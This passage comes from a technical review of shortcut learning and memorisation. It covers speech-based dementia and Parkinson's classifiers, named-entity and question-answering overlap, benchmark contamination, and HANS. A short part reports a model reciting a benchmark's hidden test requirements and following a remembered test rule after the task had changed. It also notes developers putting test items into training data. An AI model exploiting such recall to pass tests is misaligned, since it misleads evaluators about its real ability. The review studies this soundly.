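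They also applied five noise-removal methods to the original Pitt recordings. Models trained on the processed speech did better when the Lu recordings were processed the same way, but still worse than a model trained and tested on unprocessed speech. A mismatch between the training and test data therefore explains only part of the loss. The processing may also remove or distort signs of the disease.

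A test of the audio language model Kimi-Audio supports this. The model had no fine-tuning that could have taught it to associate noise with a diagnosis, but it scored 0.667 on the original Pitt recordings and 0.592 on cleaned versions with the same people and words. It also classified people as having Alzheimer's disease much more often from the cleaned versions.

Both results can be right. Liu and colleagues adjusted the whole speech model during training, which gave it more freedom to learn the noise. Sun and colleagues kept their main model's speech encoder fixed, and its scores on the original and cleaned versions of Pitt were similar, so it may never have relied much on the noise. For such a model, cleaning could do some harm and bring little benefit. The Lu corpus also has only 56 recordings, so a score of 0.745 has a standard error of about 6 points, and small differences between training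 sets are uncertain.

### Dementia markers that change direction

In *Why Alzheimer's Speech Screening Fails to Generalize*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared four corpora, one in English (Pitt) and three in Mandarin. They measured 70 features of speech and language that clinicians can interpret, such as the length of pauses and the share of pronouns. For each feature and corpus, they calculated the difference between people with cognitive problems and healthy controls, divided by the standard deviation. For 59 of the 70 features, the difference was positive in at least one corpus and negative in at least one other.

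Even a tiny difference in the opposite direction puts a feature in this count, so the count is less striking than it seems. If a feature were unrelated to dementia and its direction in each corpus were random, the chance that four corpora would disagree would be 1 − 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 87.5%, which is about 61 features out of 70. The result suggests that most of these features are unreliable across corpora, but it does not suggest that 59 strong signs of dementia in one corpus become signs of health in another.

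The individual features are more informative. People with cognitive problems used a higher share of pronouns in all four corpora. They were silent for a larger share of the time in three corpora and a smaller share in the fourth, NCMMSC, which mixes picture descriptions with conversation and tests of verbal fluency. Silence may well have different causes in these tasks. When someone describes a picture, a long pause can be a sign of difficulty, but in a conversation it also depends on the other person.

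Models based on learned representations also performed unevenly. Lu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the output of XLM-R, a multilingual text model, and of Wav2Vec 2.0, and held out each corpus in turn. The table gives AUC, using the twelfth layer for Wav2Vec 2.0.

| Held-out corpus | Speakers | XLM-R (text) | Wav2Vec 2.0 (sound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCMMSC | 116 | 0.520 | 0.462 |
| Pitt | 291 | 0.739 | 0.502 |
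| TAUKADIAL Mandarin | 169 | About 0.85 | 0.835 |
| Mandarin Chou | 87 | 0.968 | 0.955 |
| Average | | 0.769 | 0.688 |

The scores behind the 0.769 average range from near-perfect on one corpus to close to guessing on another. Differences in language don't fully explain this range, since the text model did better on the only English corpus than on NCMMSC, which is in Mandarin.

Scores were high on Chou and TAUKADIAL, and the sound model was almost perfect on Chou but no better than guessing on the other two corpora. Chou and TAUKADIAL may have similar patients, tasks and microphones, or they may share speakers. Both have exactly three recordings per person. Lu and colleagues gave speakers separate identifiers in each corpus, so they would have counted anyone who took part in both as two people, and they do not mention checking for this. Any shared speakers would make leave-one-corpus-out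 scores too high, for the same reason as in a random split.

To make the text model more reliable, Lu and colleagues combined it with a second classifier based on four interpretable features. They chose these features anew for each held-out corpus, using only the training corpora, and took a weighted average of the two classifiers' scores. With equal weights, the average AUC rose from 0.769 to 0.785. With three-quarters of the weight on the interpretable features, the AUC on the worst corpus rose from 0.520 to 0.615, but this gain could be due to chance, since its 95% interval is −0.004 to 0.195. GroupDRO, a standard method that gives more weight to whichever training corpus the model performs worst on, did not help. Its average AUC was 0.766 and its worst was 0.504.

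### Parkinson's disease: recordings, languages and patients

When a model fails on a new corpus, the recordings, the language and the patients have usually all changed. *Motor, Cognitive, or Corpus?* (Kopar, Gijsen and colleagues, 2026) separates some of these changes using Spanish, German and Czech corpora. In these corpora, both people with Parkinson's disease and healthy controls read a passage, repeat syllables quickly and hold a vowel, so repeated wording cannot indicate who has the disease.

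They trained simple classifiers on nine self-supervised speech models and on eGeMAPS, and first tested them on new speakers from the same corpus. They then compared these scores with those from three harder tests. The table gives the average change in balanced accuracy, also called UAR.

| Test recordings | What differs from the first test | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| A second take by the same test speakers | Only the take | −1.9 |
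| Spanish recordings made in other conditions | Noise level and speakers | −12.5 |
| Another corpus | Recording conditions, speakers, language and patients' stage of illness | −16.3 |

Each figure is a drop from the first test, so the figures should not be added together. The first drop may be partly an artefact, because Kopar and colleagues chose each speech model's best layer using the original takes, which tends to favor those recordings slightly.

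The second drop is the best evidence here about recording conditions, because the language and tasks stayed the same. It ranged from 2.6 points for MMS to 32.4 for eGeMAPS. On the reading task, models lost 16.3 points when trained on clean recordings and tested on noisy ones, but only 6.6 points in the reverse case. Training on varied or noisy speech may therefore be a more promising remedy than removing noise, though the comparison covers only one pair of recording conditions.

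Changing the corpus lowered scores by only about 4 points more on average than changing the recording conditions, even though it also changed the language. The two averages come from different combinations of corpora and tasks, so they don't isolate the effect of language. The patients also differed in time since diagnosis, which averaged 0.6 years for the German patients, 6.7 years for the Czech patients and 10.7 years for the main group of Spanish patients. A model trained on people with advanced disease may miss early cases even if the language and microphones are identical. This problem comes from recruitment, but unlike the base-rate shortcut, it remains when every corpus has equal numbers of patients and controls, as all three main corpora do.

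Kopar and colleagues also tested whether the classifiers specifically recognised Parkinson's disease. They applied the classifiers to a separate German group that included 18 people with Parkinson's, 36 with dementia and matched controls for each. Of 540 combinations of speech model, training data and task, only nine distinguished Parkinson's patients from their controls moderately well, and with so few people, some could have done so by chance. The best classifier trained on German speech had a balanced accuracy of 0.67. It also gave people with dementia higher scores than their controls, and could not distinguish the two diseases.

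A classifier that distinguished people with dementia from people with Parkinson's might not be detecting either disease. The dementia group was on average more than four years older, and 13 of its 36 members were women, compared with 2 of the 18 people with Parkinson's. Age, sex and education alone separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.73 to 0.75. Speech carries a good deal of information about age and sex, so a speech model could reach a similar score by picking up those differences.

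## Named entities and question answering: names and answers seen in training

*Named-entity recognition* is the task of finding the names in a text and sorting them into types, usually people, places, organisations and a miscellaneous class. A model gets credit for a name only if it marks the right words and chooses the right type. It can use the context, since an unfamiliar word after "defender" in a football report is probably a person's name. But a name usually has the same type wherever it occurs, just as a speaker normally has the same diagnosis in every recording. If "Atlanta" was always a place in the training data, the model can label it a place without using the rest of the sentence.

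To test how well memorisation alone can work, Augenstein, Derczynski and Bontcheva (2017), in *Generalisation in Named Entity Recognition*, built a lookup table that gives each name its most common label in the training data. The table ignores context, so "Google" gets the same label whether it means the company or the search engine. They compared the table with three trained systems on news, broadcasts, telephone calls, blogs and tweets. The systems usually did well where the table did, and the paper concludes that something like memorisation accounts for much of their performance. This evidence is indirect, because a corpus that often repeats a few well-known names may also be easy for a system that uses context.

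They also scored familiar and unfamiliar names separately. In within-corpus evaluation, the average F1 was 76.7 for names that occurred in the training data and 53.8 for the others. When models were trained on news from the OntoNotes corpus and tested on other corpora, the averages were 56.1 for familiar names and 47.7 for unfamiliar ones. F1 fell by 21 points for familiar names and 6 for unfamiliar ones, so the drop between corpora did not come only from having fewer familiar names. Corpora have different rules about what counts as an organisation, for example, so a label learned from one corpus can be wrong in another. One corpus of broadcast news had all its names in lower case, and the lowest F1 on it after training on capitalised names was zero.

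### Exact matches, partial matches and new names

The systems in that study dated from 2011 or earlier. Taillé, Guigue and Gallinari (2020), in *Contextualized Embeddings in Named-Entity Recognition*, ran similar tests on newer neural networks and divided the test names into three groups. An *exact match* appears in the training data in the same form and with the same type. A *partial match* shares at least one word, other than common function words, with a training name of the same type. All other names are *new*. A name that appeared in training only with a different type can therefore count as new, and a system that recalled its training label would get it wrong. Such errors make the exact matches look easier by comparison.

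They used two standard corpora, CoNLL03 (news) and OntoNotes (news, conversation and web text), and a smaller one, WNUT17 (tweets and online comments). WNUT17's designers excluded exact matches. They mapped the entity types in OntoNotes and WNUT17 to those of CoNLL03. The table gives F1 for a network using ELMo, a language model described below, with each group's share of the test names in brackets.

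| Training corpus | Test corpus | Exact match | Partial match | New | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL03 | CoNLL03 | 95.9 (52%) | 89.2 (20%) | 85.8 (28%) | 91.8 |
| OntoNotes | OntoNotes | 97.1 (69%) | 88.0 (20%) | 79.9 (11%) | 93.4 |
| WNUT17 | WNUT17 | – | 67.7 (12%) | 49.5 (88%) | 52.1 |
| CoNLL03 | OntoNotes | 94.3 (42%) | 79.2 (28%) | 72.4 (30%) | 83.4 |
| CoNLL03 | WNUT17 | 55.8 (7%) | 52.7 (14%) | 36.5 (78%) | 41.0 |

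The overlap depends heavily on the type of name. In CoNLL03, 82% of the place names in the test set exactly matched names in the training set, but only 14% of people's names did.

Training on CoNLL03 instead of OntoNotes lowered F1 on the OntoNotes test set by 10 points. If we treat F1 as a weighted average of the three groups, as we did earlier for seen and unseen items, the smaller share of exact matches accounts for about 4 or 5 of those points. The rest comes from lower scores within each group. CoNLL03 also has less than a quarter as many training sentences as OntoNotes, which may explain some of the drop.

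Familiar names are not always easy to recognize. After training on CoNLL03, the network had an F1 of only 55.8 on WNUT17 names that exactly matched names in the training data, although a lookup table built from that data would contain all of them. The network may have missed familiar names in unfamiliar contexts, or it may have wrongly marked other words as names, which also lowers F1.

### What contextual embeddings added

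ELMo, BERT and Flair produce *contextual embeddings*, in which a word's vector depends on the words around it. They learn to do this by predicting words or characters in large amounts of unlabelled text. A named-entity recogniser can also learn to use context from its own labelled corpus, through a layer that passes information along the sentence in both directions.

Taillé and colleagues separated these two sources of context by removing each from the ELMo network. The table gives F1 on new names after training on CoNLL03.

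| Context available to the model | CoNLL03 | OntoNotes | WNUT17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 68.6 | 56.8 | 32.4 |
| Learned from CoNLL03 | 83.5 | 66.1 | 32.6 |
| Learned from unlabelled text | 80.1 | 69.5 | 37.5 |
| Both | 85.8 | 72.4 | 36.5 |

In CoNLL03, the two sources together raised F1 by 17 points for new names but only from 92.2 to 95.9 for exact matches. A test set full of exact matches therefore hides much of the benefit of context, as the official split of Fluent Speech Commands hid the benefit of pretraining. When the network could use context learned from CoNLL03, contextual embeddings raised the overall score by only 1.1 points on CoNLL03, compared with 2.9 on OntoNotes and 3.4 on WNUT17.

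A model that uses context can still fail on another corpus. Context learned from CoNLL03 added 15 points for new names in that corpus, 9 in OntoNotes and almost nothing in WNUT17. Augenstein and colleagues note that CoNLL03 contains many cricket reports, in which players' names occur in similar contexts. A model could learn those contexts and use them to label new players, but they would not help it with tweets. Context learned from unlabelled text was more useful on OntoNotes and WNUT17, probably because that text was much more varied.

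Even with almost no context, the model scored 68.6 on names in CoNLL03 that it had not seen in training. Capital letters and typical endings often show that a word is a name, and a new name's embedding may resemble those of names seen in training.

### Large language models and unfamiliar names

Large language models can now match specialised systems on CoNLL03. Zhan, Wang and Huang fine-tuned eight of them in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026), and the best reached an F1 of 93.85, compared with 93.64 for the best specialised system they tested against. To check for memorised labels, they replaced "person", "place" and the other types with arbitrary letters. The average F1 changed by less than 0.2 points, and they concluded that the models do not rely on memorised links between names and labels.

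The experiment suggests only that the models did not need to have memorised the original labels before fine-tuning. It does not rule out memorising names during fine-tuning, because the letters were the same throughout the training and test data, and a model could learn that "Atlanta" is a C as easily as that it is a place. In the experiment on spoken requests, Agrawal and Ganapathy made this kind of memorisation harder by constantly changing the symbols.

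Sarkar, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *Padārtha*, scored familiar and unfamiliar names separately. Their corpus is the *Mahābhārata*, a Sanskrit epic, and they chose test verses that contain rare names. About half of the names in the test set appear in a form not found in the training data. The table gives recall, the percentage of names that a model found and assigned to the correct one of five broad types. The models without fine-tuning received five labelled examples with each request.

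| Model | Fine-tuned | Familiar names | Unfamiliar names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | No | 59.3 | 26.5 |
| Gemma 4 12B | Yes | 77.0 | 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | No | 30.4 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Yes | 81.8 | 25.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | No | 86.3 | 67.2 |

Fine-tuning raised Gemma's recall by 18 points for familiar names but by less than 1 for unfamiliar ones, as would be expected if it had mainly learned a list of names. However, fine-tuning also made Gemma mark fewer words as names, which tends to make a model miss more of them. The share of its answers that were right rose from 48% to 79%. Even before fine-tuning, Gemma's recall was 33 points lower for unfamiliar names, so they are also harder for other reasons. Sarkar and colleagues compared exact forms, so some of the unfamiliar names may be familiar ones with different grammatical endings.

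They found clearer signs of recall among 1,227 names whose correct type was not their most common type in the training data. Three fine-tuned models, including Gemma and Qwen, gave these names a wrong type 27% to 33% of the time, at least as often as they gave the right one.

Gemini did much better on unfamiliar names, but the epic is widely available, so Gemini may have learned many of the names before the test. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some language models' internal representations contain enough information to reproduce up to 65% of the names in a test set exactly, without the surrounding sentence. Frequent names were easier to reproduce. A name absent from the fine-tuning data may therefore not be new to the model.

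### Questions that repeat in other words

In *open-domain question answering*, a model receives a factual question without a passage that contains the answer. Some models search Wikipedia, while *closed-book* models rely on what they learned in training. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) examined three standard corpora. None contains exact duplicate questions, but all three were split at random into training and test sets.

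To find reworded questions, they took 1,000 questions from each test set and showed annotators training questions with similar answers.

| Corpus | Test questions with a paraphrase in training | Test answers found in training |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 33.6% | 71.7% |
| Natural Questions | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| WebQuestions | 27.5% | 57.9% |

In a sample of 100 paraphrase pairs, 81 differed by only one or two words. For example, the test question "who played pink in pink floyd the wall" matches the training question "who played pink in the movie the wall".

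They then compared several models with a *nearest-neighbour* baseline, which finds the most similar training question and returns its answer. This baseline can only give answers that appear in the training data. The table gives the percentage of Natural Questions that each model answered correctly.

| Model | Searches Wikipedia | All questions | Repeated question | New question, familiar answer | New answer |
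|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder | Yes | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| RAG | Yes | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
| T5-11B | No | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART | No | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Nearest neighbour | No | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

Copying the answer to the most similar training question was as accurate overall as BART, a closed-book model with a much larger network. This baseline scored higher on TriviaQA (28.9 against 26.7) and slightly lower on WebQuestions (26.4 against 27.4). BART's scores on these corpora therefore give almost no evidence that it could do more than recall training answers.

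Repeated questions may also be easier for other reasons. Lewis and colleagues note that common answers, such as countries and public figures, should be rarer among the new questions. But difficulty alone cannot explain BART's score of 0.8%, because RAG, which uses BART to write its answers, scored 24.8% on the same questions with the help of Wikipedia.

### When the training data contain the test

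A large language model learns from so much text that the text may include the test itself. A *benchmark* is a standard test that developers use to compare models, and many benchmarks are public. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways benchmark items enter training data, a problem called *contamination*. Developers may collect the original files from the web, along with blog posts and worked solutions that discuss them. The material used for fine-tuning may contain similar questions, and some developers include test items to raise their scores.

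The usual check looks for n-grams, of either words or characters, that occur in both the test and the training data. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) uses sequences of 50 characters, starting at each word of a test item. The item's overlap is

η = (sequences found in the training text) / (all sequences in the item).

An item is "clean" if η is below 20%, "dirty" if it is at least 80%, and "suspicious" in between. OpenAI used sequences of 13 words for GPT-3.

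Paraphrases escape such checks because changing a few words breaks up the long sequences. The Pink Floyd question has only eight words and 38 characters, too few for either kind of sequence. A longer question in TriviaQA is about the North Sea island where Saint Aidan and Saint Cuthbert both lived. Its match in the training data is about where Aidan founded a monastery, and mentions a folk-rock band named after the island. The two questions have the same answer but share no long sequence. Lowering n would catch more paraphrases, but it would also flag many unrelated texts that use the same stock phrases.

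Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much these checks miss. They searched a sample of the published training data of the language model Olmo 3 for items that require the same solution as a test item. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a test of basic programming, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, which are harder. The 13-word check would have removed 0.1% of the matching pairs for MBPP and 6.1% for CodeForces.

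The matches that Spiesberger and colleagues found for every MBPP problem are less worrying because they include training items that pose a more general version of the problem. One MBPP task is to flatten a nested list. Programmers often need to do this, so any large collection of code is likely to contain solutions, and a model can legitimately learn from them.

### Recall of an item or practice for the test

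Spiesberger and colleagues also tested how training on duplicates affects accuracy. They split each benchmark randomly in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies of one half with worked solutions, and tested it on both halves. The table gives the approximate gain in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Training material | Half used for training | Other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | Exact or reworded copies | 20 | 20 |
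| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | Exact copies | 11.5 | 6.5 |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 17 | 9 |
| MBPP | Reworded copies | 2 | 7 |

Since the halves are random, recall of particular items should raise the score only on the half used for training. The difference between the two columns, at most 8 points, is a rough estimate of the effect of recall. The difference is negative for reworded MBPP problems, which suggests that differences of a few points may be noise. Most of the improvement also appeared on problems the model had not seen, so it must have learned something about how to solve that benchmark's problems.

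Spiesberger and colleagues call this "shallow generalization" because scores on related benchmarks mostly did not improve. Their evidence that the generalization is shallow is weaker. They compared MuSR with a set of detective puzzles on which Olmo 3 scored close to chance, and ZebraLogic with a science test. A model could have become better at logic puzzles in general without improving on either comparison test.

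They estimate that about 4 in 10,000 items in Olmo 3's training data duplicate a test item in this broad sense. Adding reworded MuSR problems at even that low rate raised three models' scores on other MuSR problems by 10 to 11 points. However, they found no duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched, so this result does not show that Olmo 3's own MuSR score was inflated.

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) isolates recall with 2,048 four-option programming tasks whose answers a model cannot work out, because an arbitrary private list determines which option is right. Singh trained one version of a model on the answers to half of the tasks and another on the answers to the rest, so each task could be tested on a version that had seen its answer and one that had not. Versions that had not seen the answer were right about 25% of the time, the rate for guessing, and accuracy was 3.2 to 10.7 percentage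 points higher for versions that had seen it, across two models and two programming languages.

The advantage was almost the same, at 3.2 to 10.3 points, when Singh reworded the tasks. Rewording an old benchmark may therefore not prevent recall. However, each task had a unique code linking it to its answer, which a model could recognise whatever the wording, and ordinary benchmark questions have no such code. The size of the gain also depends on how strongly the training changes the model, so it can't be used to correct real benchmark scores.

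### Models that recite the test

Some models can reproduce test items word for word. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four *base models*, which have learned to continue text but have had little or no training to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, let it continue past the answer, and counted the other test items it reproduced in full with their answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and 80% of GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems. It also preserved a spelling mistake in one problem. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and 1% of GSM8K.

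They then recalculated each model's average score over 20 benchmarks, counting every recited item as wrong.

| Base model | Original score | Recited items counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

After the adjustment, ERNIE falls from first place to last, while two of the models lose less than 2 points. But the adjustment assumes that a model could not have solved any of the recited items by itself. On GSM8K, it lowers ERNIE's score from 91% to 17%, when the highest score still possible was 20%. These figures imply that ERNIE was right on about 86% of the items it did not recite and 92% of those it did, so leaving out the recited items would have lowered its score by only about 5 points.

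That smaller figure is not reliable either, because the model may have learned the remaining items without reciting them. A model can also benefit from paraphrases of test items, which checking for recitation does not count. The recitations are strong evidence that ERNIE had trained on the tests, but they do not show how well it would have done without that training.

### Freshly written copies of a benchmark

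For a large language model, the closest equivalent of a cross-corpus test is a new benchmark written to the same specification as an old one. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, made one for GSM8K and called it GSM1k. They had people write problems without a language model's help, matched the number of solution steps and the size of the answers to the original, and kept 1,205 problems. They initially withheld the benchmark to keep it out of training data.

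Two tests with people checked how closely GSM1k matched GSM8K. When people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem among four from GSM8K, they were right 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, another group solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems, so the GSM1k problems were apparently no harder.

Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k, and most versions of Phi and Mistral scored lower. The leading models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Even the models with large drops had not merely memorised answers. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

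Contamination is only one possible reason for the drops. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that GSM1k could be harder than GSM8K in some unmatched way, or that models could have adapted to GSM8K's style. The human results and the leading models' stable scores make it less likely that GSM1k is harder, though a slightly harder test might affect only weaker models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also cautions that the differences between model families do not isolate the effect of contamination.

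Zhang and colleagues tested the contamination explanation by measuring the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K, since models usually assign higher probabilities to text they have trained on. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger drops, with clear exceptions. A Mistral model had one of the largest drops but assigned the text a fairly low probability, and the Llemma models had almost no drop even though their training data included a few GSM8K problems. A developer can also fit a model to a benchmark without training on it, by collecting similar problems or keeping whichever version scores best. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) warns that this can happen gradually as a field develops methods that suit a popular benchmark, and recommends holding back some test items.

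A more recent benchmark, MaxxBench (2026), changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from the benchmark DeepSWE instead of replacing the tasks, and updates the tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that the success rate of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and that of Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops are larger than those on GSM1k, but the altered tasks may simply be harder. The drop for a model that had never been trained on the original tasks would show how much harder the altered ones are.

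There is more direct evidence that Kimi K3.1 Pro recalled parts of another programming benchmark, Terminal-Bench. One task is to write a piece of music in the style of a Bach chorale, and its hidden tests check that each of the four voices stays within a certain range. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges, although the instructions did not mention them. When solving tasks normally, it stated what appeared to be hidden requirements on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3.

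### When recall is useful

Recalling an answer and working it out give the same result unless the question is new or the answer has changed. For example, Natural Questions includes the question of who has scored the most goals in the Premier League, and the answer is Alan Shearer. If someone breaks the record, a model that relies on recall will still answer Shearer, whereas one that searches an up-to-date source can give the new name. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a similar failure in Kimi K3.1, which kept following a remembered test rule after researchers had changed the task to contradict it.

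When answers are stable, recalling them can be efficient and effective. Lewis and colleagues point out that a nearest-neighbour system with a well-chosen list of questions and answers needs little memory. The questions in Natural Questions come from real searches, and people repeat one another's questions. If future users repeat the training questions as often as the test set does, the overall score is a fair estimate of how well the model will serve them, and a score on new questions alone would be an underestimate.

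The share of names that a model has already seen in training falls when the topics and people in the text change. Augenstein and colleagues give the example of places in the news, which included Iraq and Kuwait in 1991 but Atlanta, Bosnia and Kabul in 1996. Taillé and colleagues argue that the overlap in standard named-entity corpora is unrealistic because a model in use has to process far more documents than it was trained on. But if the new documents came from the same period and sources as CoNLL03, about half of their names would still exactly match names in the training data, however many documents there were. Before using a model on new material, a team can label a small sample and run a lookup table of training names on it, which quickly shows how many names the model could get right from memory alone.

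## Sentence inference: models that judge by shared words

Memorizing names or answers from the training data doesn't help a model when every test sentence is new, but the model can still use a shortcut if the cue is inside the test item. In *natural language inference*, each item is a pair of sentences, and the model decides whether the second (the *hypothesis*) follows from the first (the *premise*). The usual labels are *entailment* (it follows), *contradiction* (it conflicts with the premise) and *neutral* (neither). In this section, overlap means words shared by the premise and hypothesis, not words shared by the training and test data.

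### How often shared words mean entailment

*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MNLI, the best-known corpus for this task, with 433,000 sentence pairs from ten kinds of written and spoken English. *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (2017) explains that crowdworkers wrote each hypothesis in response to a premise. One of the two test sets uses the same kinds of text as the training set, and the other uses different kinds. But crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses for both, so a cue from the way they write would help a model on either.

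In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) looked for such a cue by counting how many training pairs fit three simple rules that each predict entailment, and how many broke them.

| Predict entailment if the hypothesis is | Pairs that fit | Pairs that break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Made up only of words from the premise (word overlap) | 2,158 | 261 |
| An unbroken stretch of the premise (subsequence) | 1,274 | 72 |
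| A complete grammatical unit of the premise (constituent) | 1,004 | 58 |

When all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise, the label is entailment 89% of the time. Even the 261 exceptions do little to make a model learn grammar. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could label those correctly with another shortcut, predicting contradiction whenever only the premise is negative.

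McCoy and colleagues suspect that any inference corpus written by crowdworkers would have the same gap. Some newer datasets at least contain the same cue. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports that guessing among the three labels from word overlap alone gave a weighted F1 of 57% before filtering and 40% on the hard version of the filtered data.

### The HANS test

To find out whether models had learned these rules, McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). They wrote ten sentence templates for each rule, five where the rule gives the right answer and five where it fails, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. The table shows an example of each rule failing.

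| Rule | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | The doctors visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Subsequence | The senator near the lawyer danced. | The lawyer danced. |
| Constituent | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. | The actor slept. |

The nouns in HANS are plausible subjects or objects of the verbs, so a model could not reject a hypothesis merely for being absurd. Every verb occurs at least 50 times in the MNLI training data in the relevant constructions. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear.

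BERT, one of the best models at the time, scored 84% on MNLI after training on it. The table gives its accuracy on HANS in per cent.

| | Word overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis follows | 95 | 99 | 98 |
| Hypothesis does not follow | 16 | 4 | 16 |

BERT predicted entailment for nearly everything rather than guessing at random, even though the average of the six scores, 55%, is close to chance. Three older networks did the same, with 1% to 11% accuracy on the pairs where the hypothesis does not follow.

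Sentence difficulty does not explain this pattern. Crowdworkers labeled 76% of HANS pairs correctly, and three linguists labeled 97% correctly. The crowdworkers were about equally accurate whether the hypothesis followed from the premise (75%) or not (77%), so they had no general tendency to answer "entailment".

BERT seems to have the necessary grammar. It does well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects, yet it scored 0% when HANS swapped the two. McCoy and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned from MNLI how this knowledge bears on inference. However, BERT did not always follow the rules. It was right about half the time on clauses introduced by words such as "if" and "unless", so it had learned something about what those words imply.

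### Swapped words in paraphrase data

Models have the same weakness in paraphrase detection, the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. Quora Question Pairs, a corpus of real questions, has about 1,000 pairs that contain exactly the same words, and 80% of those are paraphrases. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) introduced pairs for which shared words are an unreliable cue, such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?". A program swapped words or names of the same type within a sentence, and a language model filtered out unnatural results. People then corrected the sentences, and five annotators judged each pair.

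BERT trained on the Quora corpus correctly classified 90.5% of that corpus's test pairs but only 33.5% of the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. About 31% of those PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so a model that called every pair a paraphrase would do almost as well. A change of topic is unlikely to explain the drop, because both sets of pairs come from Quora.

### One hundred runs of the same model

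BERT's results on HANS came from a single training run. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the random starting weights of the final classification layer and the order of the training examples. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and its HANS rows cover only pairs where the hypothesis does not follow.

| Test | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
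|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI development set | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 |
| HANS, word overlap | 5 | 28 | 55 |
| HANS, subsequence | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| HANS, constituent | 3 | 13 | 24 |

On sentence pairs that swap subject and object, the runs' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. They were much more alike on MNLI, where two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of sentence pairs on average.

Too few MNLI pairs distinguish the rules for the score to show which one a run has learned. The 261 exceptions make up 0.07% of the 392,702 training pairs. If they are equally rare in the development set, only about 7 of its 9,815 pairs break the word-overlap rule. A model that got all of those wrong would score only 0.07 points lower than one that got them all right, while the standard error of an accuracy near 84% on a set this size is about 0.4 points. A team that kept the run with the highest MNLI score would therefore learn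 almost nothing about how it handles word order.

The run that scores best on one part of a corpus may not beat the other runs on another part. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes 1,000 runs of the smaller BERT on another paraphrase corpus. The runs in the top 15% on the validation data scored only 0.09 points above average on the test data.

McCoy and colleagues think the 100 runs differ because many sets of weights fit MNLI equally well, and small random differences decide which one a run reaches. Later work supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites a finding that the runs that used grammar and the runs that mostly matched words ended up in separate low-error regions of weight space. Researchers need several runs to show that a new training method improves HANS scores, because two runs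 of the same method can differ by 50 points on the word-overlap pairs.

### Why training takes up the shortcut first

A small example shows why training can favour an unreliable cue over one that is always right. Let the label y be +1 if the hypothesis follows and −1 if it does not. The model calculates w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and answers "follows" if the result is positive. The overlap feature x₁ has size 3 (it is either +3 or −3), and its sign agrees with the label for 90% of items. The true cue x₂ has size 1 and always agrees. The *logistic loss*, which measures the error on one item, is

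ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m = y(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂).

The margin m is positive if the answer is right. *Gradient descent*, the usual way to train a network, repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the average loss fastest. Here, each item pushes w₁ by y·x₁ and w₂ by y·x₂, both multiplied by 1/(1 + e^m), which is the probability the model gives to the wrong answer. If both weights start at zero, that probability is ½ for every item, and the average pushes are

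for w₁: ½ × (0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 3) = 1.2

for w₂: ½ × 1 = 0.5.

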